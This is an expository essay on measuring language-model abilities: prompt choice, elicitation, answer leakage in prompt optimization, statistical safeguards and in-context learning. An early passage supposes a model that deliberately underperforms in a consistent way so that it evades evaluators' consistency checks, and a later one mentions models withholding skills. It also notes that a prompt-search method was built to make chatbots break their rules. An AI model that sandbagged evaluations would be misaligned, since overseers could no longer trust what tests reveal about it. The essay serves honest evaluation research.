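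Discarding inconsistent outputs can also make a weak model look better than it is. A model might add small numbers well but guess at large ones. Its guesses will vary with the wording, so the evaluator will discard them and score only the sums that the model gets right. The evaluator will notice the problem only by checking which questions are missing.

The most worrying case is a model that fails on purpose in a consistent way. If it always gives the correct sum plus one, it answers 59 to 24 + 34, and 58 to 23 + 34 however the tester words the question. It passes both parts of the test, so the evaluator would conclude that it tries to add and can't. The definition doesn't treat these answers as failed attempts, because "it adds and then adds one" explains them better than "it adds badly". But the evaluator has to think of that explanation first, or find a condition under which the model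 gives the right sum.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge some other limits. For a task like translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so there may be no irrelevant change to test. A behavioral test can't distinguish two abilities that always produce the same outputs. Any amount of behavior is also compatible with more than one explanation, particularly for a system whose workings are so opaque. They think evaluators will sometimes have to examine the model's internal activity and intervene on it.

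### Filters, refusals and the word "tried"

Whether a model has an ability can also depend on what counts as part of the model. Commercial chatbots usually come with hidden instructions and with filters that block some outputs. Harding and Sharadin treat the model's boundary as a convention. They suggest that a feature belongs to the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every test, and to the background conditions if they vary it. They therefore count only the weights and architecture as part of the model.

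If a filter catches every piece of hate speech a model writes, the model and filter together can't produce any, but the model alone still can. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps the general ability but lacks the ability in that deployment. They compare it with a vase wrapped in thick bubble wrap, which we can't break now even though we can break vases. Users of the chatbot need to know what the model can do in that deployment, whereas anyone who might obtain the weights and run them without the filter needs to know its general ability.

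A refusal is a harder case because it comes from the weights. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try to write hate speech. Most of us would say it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried, and the conditional analysis would then credit it with an ability that nobody could bring out. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that this conditional has a definite truth value here, since their notion of trying is so thin.

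Long before language models, philosophers proposed that a person can do whatever they would do if they tried or chose to. J. L. Austin objected in 1956 that a golfer who tries to hole a short putt and misses could still have holed it. This matters little for an account that requires reliable success rather than success every time. In the 1960s, Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised the more serious objection that a person may be unable to try. In Lehrer's example, a man can't bring himself to eat red candies because they remind him of drops of blood. He would eat one if he chose to, but he can't choose to. Similarly, a model with perfect refusal training would do some tasks if it tried, but it can't try.

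Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, repair the analysis by adding an intermediate step. On their account, John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. The man with the candies has no available action that ends with him eating one.

Harding and Sharadin extend this to language models. An action is available to a model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as doing it. For the perfect refuser, that probability is about zero, so on this account it is unable to do the action, which seems right.

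Saying that an action is available to someone sounds a lot like saying that they can do it, so the repaired analysis may assume part of what it was meant to explain, as the Codex definition did with the word "latent". Kittle (2023) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* that the repair doesn't escape Chisholm and Lehrer's objection. For models, the probability gives "available" a meaning of its own, but a model that withheld a skill under every permitted condition would count as unable, just like one that never had it. The evaluator could then detect unwillingness only by finding a condition that made the model try.

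Ability can also be defined without reference to trying. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, returns to the simpler idea that "can" describes what is possible, and adds the requirement that some state of the subject be causally sufficient for the result. This suits language models because testers don't have to decide what counts as an attempt. For the prompt that dictates 57, a tester would instead ask how much of the answer came from the model's own state and how much from the prompt, though separating the two may be as hard as identifying an attempt.

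### Comparing two models fairly

These definitions imply different ways to compare models. Evaluators usually give every model the same prompt. Harding and Sharadin object that this can hold back one model more than another, so it compares performance under that prompt when the evaluator wanted to compare ability. They would test each model under the conditions in which it does best, excluding conditions in which it isn't really attempting the task, such as a prompt that gives away the answer.

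Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, measured how much the choice matters. They ran six models on seven benchmarks, first with a standard prompt that didn't ask for written reasoning and then with four other prompting methods. Two of these searched automatically for good instructions or solved examples, using items separate from the test. The best method for each model raised its score by about 6 points on average, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. This is what happened to the top two models:

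| Benchmark | o3 Mini, standard prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard prompt | o3 Mini, best method | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.6% | 57.0% | 68.4% | 64.1% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 34.0% | 21.0% | 34.7% | 35.3% |
| Average of all seven | 70.9% | 64.8% | 73.2% | 69.8% |

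The medical calculations show that the same prompt can test two models under different conditions. OpenAI built o3 Mini to reason before answering whatever the prompt says, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested here, did not reason first when given the standard prompt. Asking for written reasoning raised Claude's score from about 21% to 35%. Across all models and benchmarks, that request accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and the automatic searches added only 0.1 points.

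Some of the reversals are too small to trust. The margin of error on MMLU-Pro is about 2 to 3 points for each model, roughly the size of Claude's lead. Picking the highest of several noisy scores also slightly inflates the result.

*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) found larger changes in rankings. The researchers had a language model criticize and rewrite the instructions separately for each of five leading models from 2024, on eight tasks. They compared the rankings before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average was 0.23, so only about six in ten pairs of models kept their order. After optimization, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest whose size they give, ranked first on grade-school math. They ran each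 optimization only once, so some of the changes in ranking could be due to chance.

Prompt optimization can also change how newer models rank. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started below two other models on chess puzzles and overtook both after optimization, and the best optimization method differed between models. Prompts tuned for one model also don't reliably help others. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tested prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model on several other models. These prompts raised GPT-5.4-mini's algebra score from 50% to 61%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with a handwritten prompt on both benchmarks.

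Other measurements found much smaller effects. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. A typical model's overall score moved by 0.034 between prompts, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. Models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places, but the strong group stayed ahead of the weak one. Across the six wordings in *AlienBench*, the rank correlation between pairs ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. Wording can easily change which of two similar models scores higher, but it probably can't make a poor model look like a leading one.

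That leaves room for manipulation. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The model bge-large moved from fifth place to third when its developer used its best prompt and everyone else kept the default. A developer can do this without being dishonest, simply by reporting the score from the prompt that worked best in development.

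Comparing models at their best prompts is therefore fair only if every model gets the same prompt search with the same budget, and is then scored on held-out test items, which played no part in choosing the prompt. This comparison is useful to a company that will tune its prompts anyway, but someone who will type one plain question into whichever chatbot they choose is better served by a comparison that uses the same ordinary prompts for every model.

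### Ability as a level of difficulty

Researchers can also describe ability without searching for the conditions in which a model performs best. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) contrasts reporting that a system solves 80% of a set of mazes with reporting the largest maze it can reliably solve. The percentage depends on which mazes are in the set, whereas the size is closer to a fact about the system and helps predict whether it will solve a new maze.

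Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, do this for language models with a method called ADeLe. They wrote scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand a question can make, such as quantitative reasoning or knowledge of natural science, with levels from 0 to 5+. GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of the questions.

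To profile a model, an evaluator runs it on the questions and looks at one demand at a time, keeping only the questions in which no other demand is higher. The success rate usually falls as the level of that demand rises. The evaluator fits an S-shaped curve to the success rates, and the model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and an average score of 62% on those questions. Adding many copies of the hardest questions to the test would lower the average to below 40%, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

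The ratings also help predict whether a model will succeed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple predictor for each model on the ratings and the model's past results, then measured how well it told successes from failures, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The predictors averaged 0.84 on questions like the ones they had learned from, 0.81 on new kinds of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

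Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the method, published in *Nature*, explains some old disputes about whether models can reason. Researchers who disagreed had often used tests that demanded very different levels of reasoning.

ADeLe's levels depend on the prompt, though not on the mix of questions. Two of the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, are base models that often repeated the question instead of answering it, and ADeLe gives them very low abilities. Harding and Sharadin would discard those outputs, because the models weren't attempting the task, and a few solved examples in the prompt might have got them to answer. An evaluator could measure the prompt's effect by fitting the curve twice, once with the plain prompt and once with the best prompt found, and seeing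 how far the 50% point moves.

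## How far a prompt can push a model, and when it contains the answer

A model's best-case score can come from any prompt, including one that contains the answer. An evaluator who searches widely for good prompts therefore needs to know how much of the score can come from the prompt rather than from the model's own skills.

### Which outputs a prompt can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed a question from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system into a chosen state. They take a fixed piece of text and a target output. The target is reachable if some prompt, placed before the text, makes the model produce it. The model runs at temperature zero, so each prompt gives exactly one output. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of texts and targets if

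P(no prompt of at most k tokens reaches the target) ≤ ε

If prompts of up to ten tokens reach 97% of the targets, for instance, the model is 10-0.03 controllable.

Bhargava and colleagues tested Falcon-7B, Falcon-40B and Llama-7B with one-token targets. For each target they searched for a prompt of one token, then two, and so on up to ten. For the longer prompts they used greedy coordinate gradient, a method other researchers had developed to make chatbots break their rules. It estimates which token swaps in the prompt would make the target more likely, tries them and keeps the best.

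When the target was the token that actually came next in a Wikipedia passage, the search found a working prompt more than 97% of the time. It also reached at least 85% of the 75 tokens that each model ranked as most likely to come next. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, down to the least likely token, the success rate for Falcon-7B fell to 46%. The prompts that reached unlikely targets were no longer than those that reached likely ones.

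These percentages are lower bounds, because a better search might find more prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that deciding whether any prompt of limited length produces a given output is NP-complete, even for a single question. No known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly, so a failed search is only weak evidence that no prompt exists.

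Finding a prompt that works is also weak evidence that the model has the ability. Short prompts could produce most of the 75 likeliest next tokens, and at most one of those is the token that really came next. Someone who finds a prompt that gets the right answer could probably have found one for a wrong answer, as with the earlier prompt that dictates "57". The searcher knows the target, and even a short prompt has room to specify it. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so choosing one takes 16 bits of information, and a ten-token prompt can carry 160.

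### What a prompt can make a transformer compute

Getting a model to output one particular token is much easier than getting it to answer a whole class of questions. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied what prompts can change inside a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer's attention step, every position in the text collects information from other positions, in shares that add up to 1.

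Their analysis covers ordinary prompts and two stronger methods that also leave the weights alone. A soft prompt replaces words with lists of numbers that training can set freely, so they needn't correspond to any real word. Prefix-tuning inserts such lists at every layer. Suppose that position i gives position j a share a_ij of its attention, and that a one-position prefix then takes a share p_i. The other shares become

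a_ij × (1 − p_i)

They all shrink by the same factor, so if one word got twice as much attention as another, it still does. The output of the attention step becomes

p_i × v + (1 − p_i) × (old output)

where v is a list of numbers that depends only on the prefix. The prefix can push the output toward v but can't make the layer look at the text differently. In a deeper network, this push can change what later layers attend to, so the restriction is strictest for a single layer.

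Petrov and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to sort ten digits into ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights to sort in descending order reached 85% accuracy, but training a prefix for the same task reached 0%. They then trained another small model on four tasks at once (sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two) without any signal of which to do. It chose more or less at random and got about 25% on each. A one-position prefix raised its accuracy to between 90% and 98% on whichever task the researchers chose. This is a clean case of elicitation because they knew exactly what the model had learned.

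A prefix could also combine skills. With a prefix, a larger model trained on the same four tasks learned to sort and then add one with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on a task that required it to count how often each digit appeared. Slightly changing the weights of a four-layer model, with no more trainable parameters than a prefix has, gave 92% on the counting task.

Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix-tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks one of the skills the task requires. That seems reasonable for these toy models, though Petrov and colleagues leave open how far the limits apply to large ones.

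It is riskier to conclude from a success that the model had the skill. Petrov and colleagues give a counterexample. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^V ways to assign a one-token answer to every one-token question. An ordinary one-token prompt can select at most V of them, but they built a transformer in which a single soft-prompt vector can select any of them. The vector contains the answers, one number for each question, and the network looks them up.

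Later constructions need less from the network. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) proves that one attention head with the right weights can approximate any continuous function, given a suitable prefix. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can make even a one-layer transformer with random, untrained weights approximate any function in a broad class. Each vector in the prompt encodes one known input and its output, so all the information about the function is in the prompt. Given a new input, the network averages the stored outputs, giving more weight to those whose inputs are close to the new one.

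Ordinary tokens can also supply a skill. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a single transformer that can compute anything a computer can, provided that the prompt encodes the right program and the model is allowed to write out its steps. They note that a finite prompt can't list the answers for infinitely many inputs. But the prompt does contain the method. Given a program for multiplication, this transformer would multiply numbers that nobody had multiplied before, but we would hardly say that the prompt had revealed an existing ability to do arithmetic.

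Nobody designed commercial models to run programs this way, so we need to know what a prompt can do for a model that learned from text. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) treats an ideally trained model as a predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which task it faces. Some ordinary prompt will identify the target task if it was among the tasks in pretraining, but there may be no such prompt if the task is substantially new.

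They tested a related limit on small networks that had learned to predict flips of coins with random biases. A soft prompt made the networks predict almost perfectly for a coin with a bias of 0.2. This didn't work for an even mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because evidence that narrows the guess to one coin rules out the other. Adjusting the weights worked for the mixture. Soft prompts also turned untrained transformers into good predictors of coin flips. That result fits Hsu and Lai's theorem better than it fits the idea that prompts only select among learned tasks.

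Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, proved that the number of question-and-answer pairs a transformer can reliably take from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. Each transformer also has a maximum number of pairs it can take from a prompt of any length. According to Yu and colleagues, a prompt much shorter than the answer barely changes the model's average loss on that answer, while a prompt that is far too long can outweigh the question, so that different questions get the same answer. These theorems don't give the prompt length at which these problems start in a particular commercial model.

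### Texts that a shorter prompt can produce

For memorized text, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, found a way to separate what the prompt supplies from what the weights supply. Earlier definitions counted a passage as memorized if any prompt could extract it, and so would count a passage that the prompt itself spelled out. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare lengths instead:

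Adversarial compression ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly

Under one definition, a model has memorized a text from its training data if the ratio of the text's length to the prompt's length is above a threshold, set at 1. An instruction to repeat a sentence is longer than the sentence, so it gives a ratio below 1. If two odd-looking tokens make a model recite a twenty-token quotation, the ratio is 10, and most of the quotation must have come from the weights.

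To find a short prompt that makes a model produce a given text, the search starts with five random tokens and improves them with greedy coordinate gradient. When it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and when it fails, with five more. The search can make a model produce almost any text, but the prompt is not always shorter than the text. On Pythia models, whose training data is public, it never found a shorter prompt for any of 100 random strings, or for sentences from news articles published after training. For Pythia-1.4B, it did find one for almost half of a set of famous quotations.

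The result for random strings follows from counting. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^n strings of length n but only about V^(n−1) prompts shorter than n tokens. At temperature zero, each prompt produces one output. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, prompts shorter than n tokens can therefore produce at most about one in 50,000 strings of length n, whatever the model.

The test also detects memorized text that a model doesn't recite. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested Llama 2 before and after training meant to make it forget Harry Potter, and found nearly as much compressible Harry Potter text after as before.

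Whether the same test works for skills depends on a case that Schwarzschild and colleagues set aside in a footnote. A chat model asked to "count from 1 to 1000" will do it, and the ratio of output length to prompt length is enormous. They call such prompts a gray area because it's hard to tell whether the model has memorized the sequence. The case is interesting for measuring ability because the prompt is far too short to contain the numbers, so the model must have supplied them, from memory or by counting.

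An evaluator can apply the idea to a skill by treating the full list of correct answers to a test as the text and checking whether the prompt is shorter. The test needs many questions, because a single answer such as "57" is too short to compress. The questions also need to be new, because compression can't distinguish working out an answer from remembering it. If the questions were in the training data, a short prompt may lead the model to repeat a memorized answer key.

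### Counting the bits

Bits are a better measure than token counts here, because the answer "yes" takes a whole token but settles only one question. The answers to 100 yes/no questions, with yes and no equally likely, hold 100 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can carry up to log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so ten tokens can carry about 156. One fixed ten-token prompt could therefore, in principle, encode the answers to the whole test.

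The model would still have to decode it, but that is plausible. Twenty-five hexadecimal digits hold 100 bits, and a strong model with room to write out its working could look up the answer to question 37. Soft prompts can hold much more, since a single vector of 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has space for 12,288 yes/no answers.

A prompt needs fewer bits for an imperfect score. To get a share p of N balanced yes/no questions right takes roughly

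N × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits

which for p = 90% is about 0.53 bits per question. So 90% on 100 questions takes 53 bits, and four tokens can hold that. On 1,000 questions it takes 531 bits, far more than ten tokens can hold. If the correct answers were coin flips, the chance that any ten-token prompt at all would get 90% right is at most 2^(156 − 0.53N). That is about 11% for 300 questions and practically zero for 400.

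Choosing the prompt that scores best on the test items also adds information about the answers, even if no prompt contains one. Choosing among 1,024 prompts adds up to 10 bits, since 1,024 = 2¹⁰. If a model guesses blindly on ten yes/no questions, independently under each prompt, there is a 63% chance that it gets all ten right under at least one prompt. On 100 questions, it would get about 66 right under the best prompt. Reading that prompt wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is an ordinary instruction that scored well by chance. Real prompts produce similar answers to one another, so the gain is usually smaller.

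Choosing a separate prompt for each question can reveal much more about the answers than choosing one prompt for all of them. Picking the best of twenty wordings for each problem, as Thakur and colleagues did for their best-case scores, can add up to 4.3 bits of information about each answer, and a yes/no question needs only one.

### When optimizers leak

Prompt optimizers sometimes put answers in the prompt. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes a system that gradually improves the guidelines a language model follows when writing prompts. Most of the prompts were genuine, but a few copied the answer word for word. No guideline included an instruction to do this, but the optimizer still overrated some guidelines because prompts written with them had accidentally leaked the answer.

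The researchers therefore scored how much each prompt overlapped with the answer, and set a limit that 99% of well-specified prompts would pass. This filter misses prompts that paraphrase the answer or give only the conclusion. *EMO* (2026) adds a better barrier by never showing the correct answer to the model that criticizes the prompts. That model can then leak only an answer it worked out itself.

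An optimized prompt can also contain information about the test as a whole. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes an optimizer applied to logic puzzles whose possible answers were yes, no and "unknown". "Unknown" was rarely correct, and the model gave it too often. The optimized prompt stated that the puzzles always have definite answers, which was false but raised the score without making the model better at logic. The researchers call this "prevalence hacking".

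Ordinary overfitting, in which a prompt suits the particular items used to choose it, is more common than copying. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 runs in which an optimizer changed the prompt. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the items that guided the search but by only 5.2 points on new ones. Of the experiment's 19 final prompts, including two that the optimizer left unchanged, 16 contained no eight-word sequence from the benchmark's examples. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an agent optimizing prompts for problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, noted that advice about specific topics helped on the training problems but hurt on others, and then switched to simplifying its prompts.

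### Safeguards

An evaluator can rule out most of these leaks by using one prompt for every item and scoring it on held-out items. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sense of how much this helps. To be 95% sure that a measured accuracy is within 5 points of the true one, for every prompt that the search might have returned, it is enough to have

N = [ln M + ln(2 / 0.05)] / (2 × 0.05²) test items

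where M is the number of possible prompts.

| Possible prompts | Items needed |
|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | about 740 |
| 1,024 candidates | about 2,100 |
| Any ten-token prompt | about 22,000 |
| Any 100-token prompt | about 217,000 |

These are worst-case figures. Yu and colleagues derive a bound that also grows in proportion to prompt length, and prove that no general guarantee can avoid this growth. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another. The final test then scores only one prompt, so 740 items are enough however many prompts the search tried.

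The held-out items should also differ from the search items in the ways that matter for the claim. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses separate topics for the two sets, and notes that this detects overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Separate topics won't expose the false advice about logic puzzles if "unknown" is just as rare in the new set, so the evaluator has to change the mix of correct answers.

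Research on probes, which read properties from a model's internal activity, provides a further check. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced control tasks to measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than the model. For example, a probe that labels words as nouns or verbs gets a second task in which each word has a random label. Nothing in the model corresponds to those labels, so the probe has to learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the method on 50 probes, and every probe trained on the real labels beat its counterpart trained on shuffled ones.

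The same control works for prompts. The evaluator shuffles the answer key, runs the same search with the same budget and scores the best prompt on the items it searched over. If the search reaches 70% on shuffled yes/no answers, up to about 20 points of a real score on those items could come from the search rather than from the model's skill. Every prompt scores about 50% on new items with shuffled answers, so a different control is more useful there. The evaluator could assign a random answer to each category, such as "yes" for every question about rivers, and see whether the search finds a prompt that gets the model to apply this rule to new questions.

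*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random control tasks look little like language, since the best way to solve them is to memorize the labels and guess the most common one for unfamiliar words. The objection applies to prompts too. A prompt might convey a method better than a random table of answers, in which case the control would understate how much the prompt contributed. A model that can already give the true answers may also be harder to prompt into giving false ones.

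Testing on held-out questions doesn't show whether a prompt taught the model a method, because the method works on new questions too. A 200-token explanation of long multiplication, or a few solved examples, could raise a model's score on every multiplication problem. Capping the prompt's length limits how much of a method it can contain. For soft prompts, the cap should be in bits. No single cap is obviously right, so the evaluator can search for prompts separately at 10, 50 and 200 tokens and report all three scores. If 10 tokens are enough, the model probably already knew how to multiply, but if the score jumps only when there's room for the instructions, the prompt may have taught the model how.

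## Whether solved examples in the prompt show a skill or teach it

Solved examples can carry a method into a prompt, but they can also simply show the model what task the evaluator has in mind.

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with no label. A model that labels the fourth correctly may already have been able to judge reviews and used the examples only to identify the task. Or it may have learned from the three examples how the reviews relate to the labels. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning, although they disagree about how much learning it involves.

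### Examples that locate a task

OpenAI found that GPT-3, its 2020 model, usually scored higher when the prompt contained more examples, and many people concluded that it was learning from them. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples mostly indicate which task to perform, out of those the model learned during pretraining. Their main case was translation from French. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to teach French, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have learned most of the language during pretraining.

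One version of GPT-3 scored 33.3 on translation from French when the prompt contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and the French sentence. The score is in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The same version scored 27.9 with OpenAI's prompt format and ten examples. Adding one example to the plain prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because GPT-3 continued the example as if it were part of a story. On a smaller version, OpenAI's format with ten examples scored higher than the plain prompt, 25.1 to 23.5.

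Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave this idea a mathematical form. To predict a document well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, which they call its concept. A prompt with examples leads to the same inference:

P(output | prompt) = Σ over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

"Marie Curie was" could continue with "Polish" or "a physicist". If the prompt begins with "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", it is probably giving nationalities. Suppose nationality and occupation start out equally likely, and each example is four times as probable under nationality. Then the probability of nationality is 80% after one example and about 98% after three.

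Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a model gives the best possible answer if the right concept is different enough from the others. They assumed that the pretraining data included the right concept. Their theory therefore explains how examples could bring out a skill the model already has, but it doesn't rule out that examples sometimes teach a new one.

Harding and Sharadin connect this theory to their account of ability, in which the concept that the examples specify is the task the model should try. A model that fails without examples and succeeds with them would then have had the ability already. However, a model that learned the task from the examples would also be trying it, so on their account both models would have the ability, and telling them apart would require an experiment.

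### Wrong labels and meaningless labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, gave models 16 examples with random labels, so a glowing review might be labeled "negative". They tested six models, including GPT-3, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, computing each model's answers in two ways. The models scored 0 to 5 points lower with random labels than with correct ones, but still did much better than with no examples.

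When there are only two labels, about half of randomly assigned labels are right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tested examples in which every label was wrong. In multiple choice, the model GPT-J kept 97% of the improvement it got from correct examples, but in classification its score fell by nearly 10%.

Other features of the examples mattered more. Scores usually fell by 3 to 16 points when random sentences from elsewhere replaced the example texts. Listing texts without labels, or labels without texts, was about as bad as giving no examples. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the models what sort of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out.

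This is good evidence of elicitation, because random labels contain no information about which reviews are positive. If a model fails when asked plainly and succeeds after randomly labeled examples, its first failure wasn't due to inability. But the result has exceptions. Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and Min and colleagues mention later work in which reversed labels substantially reduced performance.

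Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, distinguished task recognition (identifying a familiar task) from task learning (picking up a new link between inputs and labels). They tested three families of models on 16 classification tasks, with correct, random or abstract labels. In the abstract condition, numbers replaced the usual label words and the prompt gave no other hint about the task. Positive reviews might be labeled "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next, so the model could tell which number meant positive only from the examples.

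With random labels, accuracy barely changed as models got larger or prompts included more examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, was about 10 points better than chance after eight examples. With abstract labels, small models did badly regardless of the number of examples, but large models improved steadily with more examples. After 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones.

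Large models can learn something from examples, but in this experiment they often learned very little. With two classes and two labels, there are only two ways to match them. The model still has to distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the examples only show which label to use for each. Pan and colleagues accept that this kind of learning may be an advanced form of recognition.

### Current models

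*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) traces how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use arbitrary labels. Parts of the model called attention heads match the class of the new sentence with the classes of the examples and copy the matching label. If the labels are meaningful words, part of the model's preference still comes from this matching and copying, and a separate part comes from what the words mean. A model can therefore both locate a familiar task and learn new labels when answering the same question.

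Models sometimes follow the usual meaning of a label instead of the examples in the prompt. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swaps the labels consistently, so that every positive review is marked negative, and finds that small models cannot follow the swap. By contrast, *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers* (2026) tests a small transformer with no earlier knowledge of the labels. It got 78% on an artificial classification task, but fell to chance when the labels in its examples were shuffled.

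Strong models often need no examples to solve reasoning problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) gave recent models eight worked solutions, chosen by several methods, and in most cases the models did no better than with none. The solutions mainly affected the format of the answer. This fits the task location view, that examples help a model identify a task it can already do, because a model that already recognizes a math problem doesn't need that help.

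Prompts now have room for hundreds or thousands of examples, which could teach much more than the names of two classes. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) uses tests in which numbers stand for the classes and only the examples show which number means which class. One test has 151 classes, so if the numbering is arbitrary, the examples have to supply about 880 bits, compared with one bit for two classes.

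More examples don't always help. In *AdapShot* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B got 76% on a set of science questions with 256 examples and 73% with 512. A smaller Llama model got only 23% on trivia questions even with 1,024 examples. We should expect this if the examples are about other facts, because solved trivia questions don't contain the answer to the next one. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) also found that scores rose and then fell as examples were added, with a sharp drop beyond 900.

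A low score after a very long prompt can therefore mean that the model lost track of the material. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a prompt and apply it. Most models solved 25% to 35% of tasks when the material was under about 4,000 tokens and 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best on the tasks with the longest material, solving 16.2%. Stronger models have come out since, but it is still hard to tell whether a model failed to learn the material or failed to read it properly.

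### Kalamang from one book

The clearest case of teaching in a prompt involves Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua with almost no text online. The benchmark *Machine Translation from One Book* gives a model a grammar, a word list and, according to *Cartridges* (2025), 375 pairs of Kalamang and English sentences. The model then has to translate new sentences.

*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) recounts the early results for translation into Kalamang. The scores use ChrF, which measures how much a translation overlaps with the reference in short strings of letters, from 0 to 100. The benchmark's creators got 45.8 with a model that could read only part of the material, while a linguist working from the same resources got 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could read the whole grammar, later got 59.1.

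Shaw and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 with different parts of the material. It scored 17.4 with none of it, 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the sentence pairs alone and 58.2 with both. The difference between the last two scores is within the margin of error.

Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, had already tested which part of the book helped with translation. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations of grammar separately. Their scores are lower because they use a stricter version of ChrF that also takes word order into account.

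| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The translated examples make up less than a fifth of the book and account for nearly all of the improvement. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book still gave a score 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid out the same examples more cleanly, with a word-by-word analysis of each. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. That would explain why the explanations alone helped a little, since they also contain Kalamang words.

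A small translation model that Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned on the book's sentence pairs scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost exactly what Gemini scored with the whole book in its prompt. The information in the sentences seems to have mattered more than whether the model received it through fine-tuning or in the prompt.

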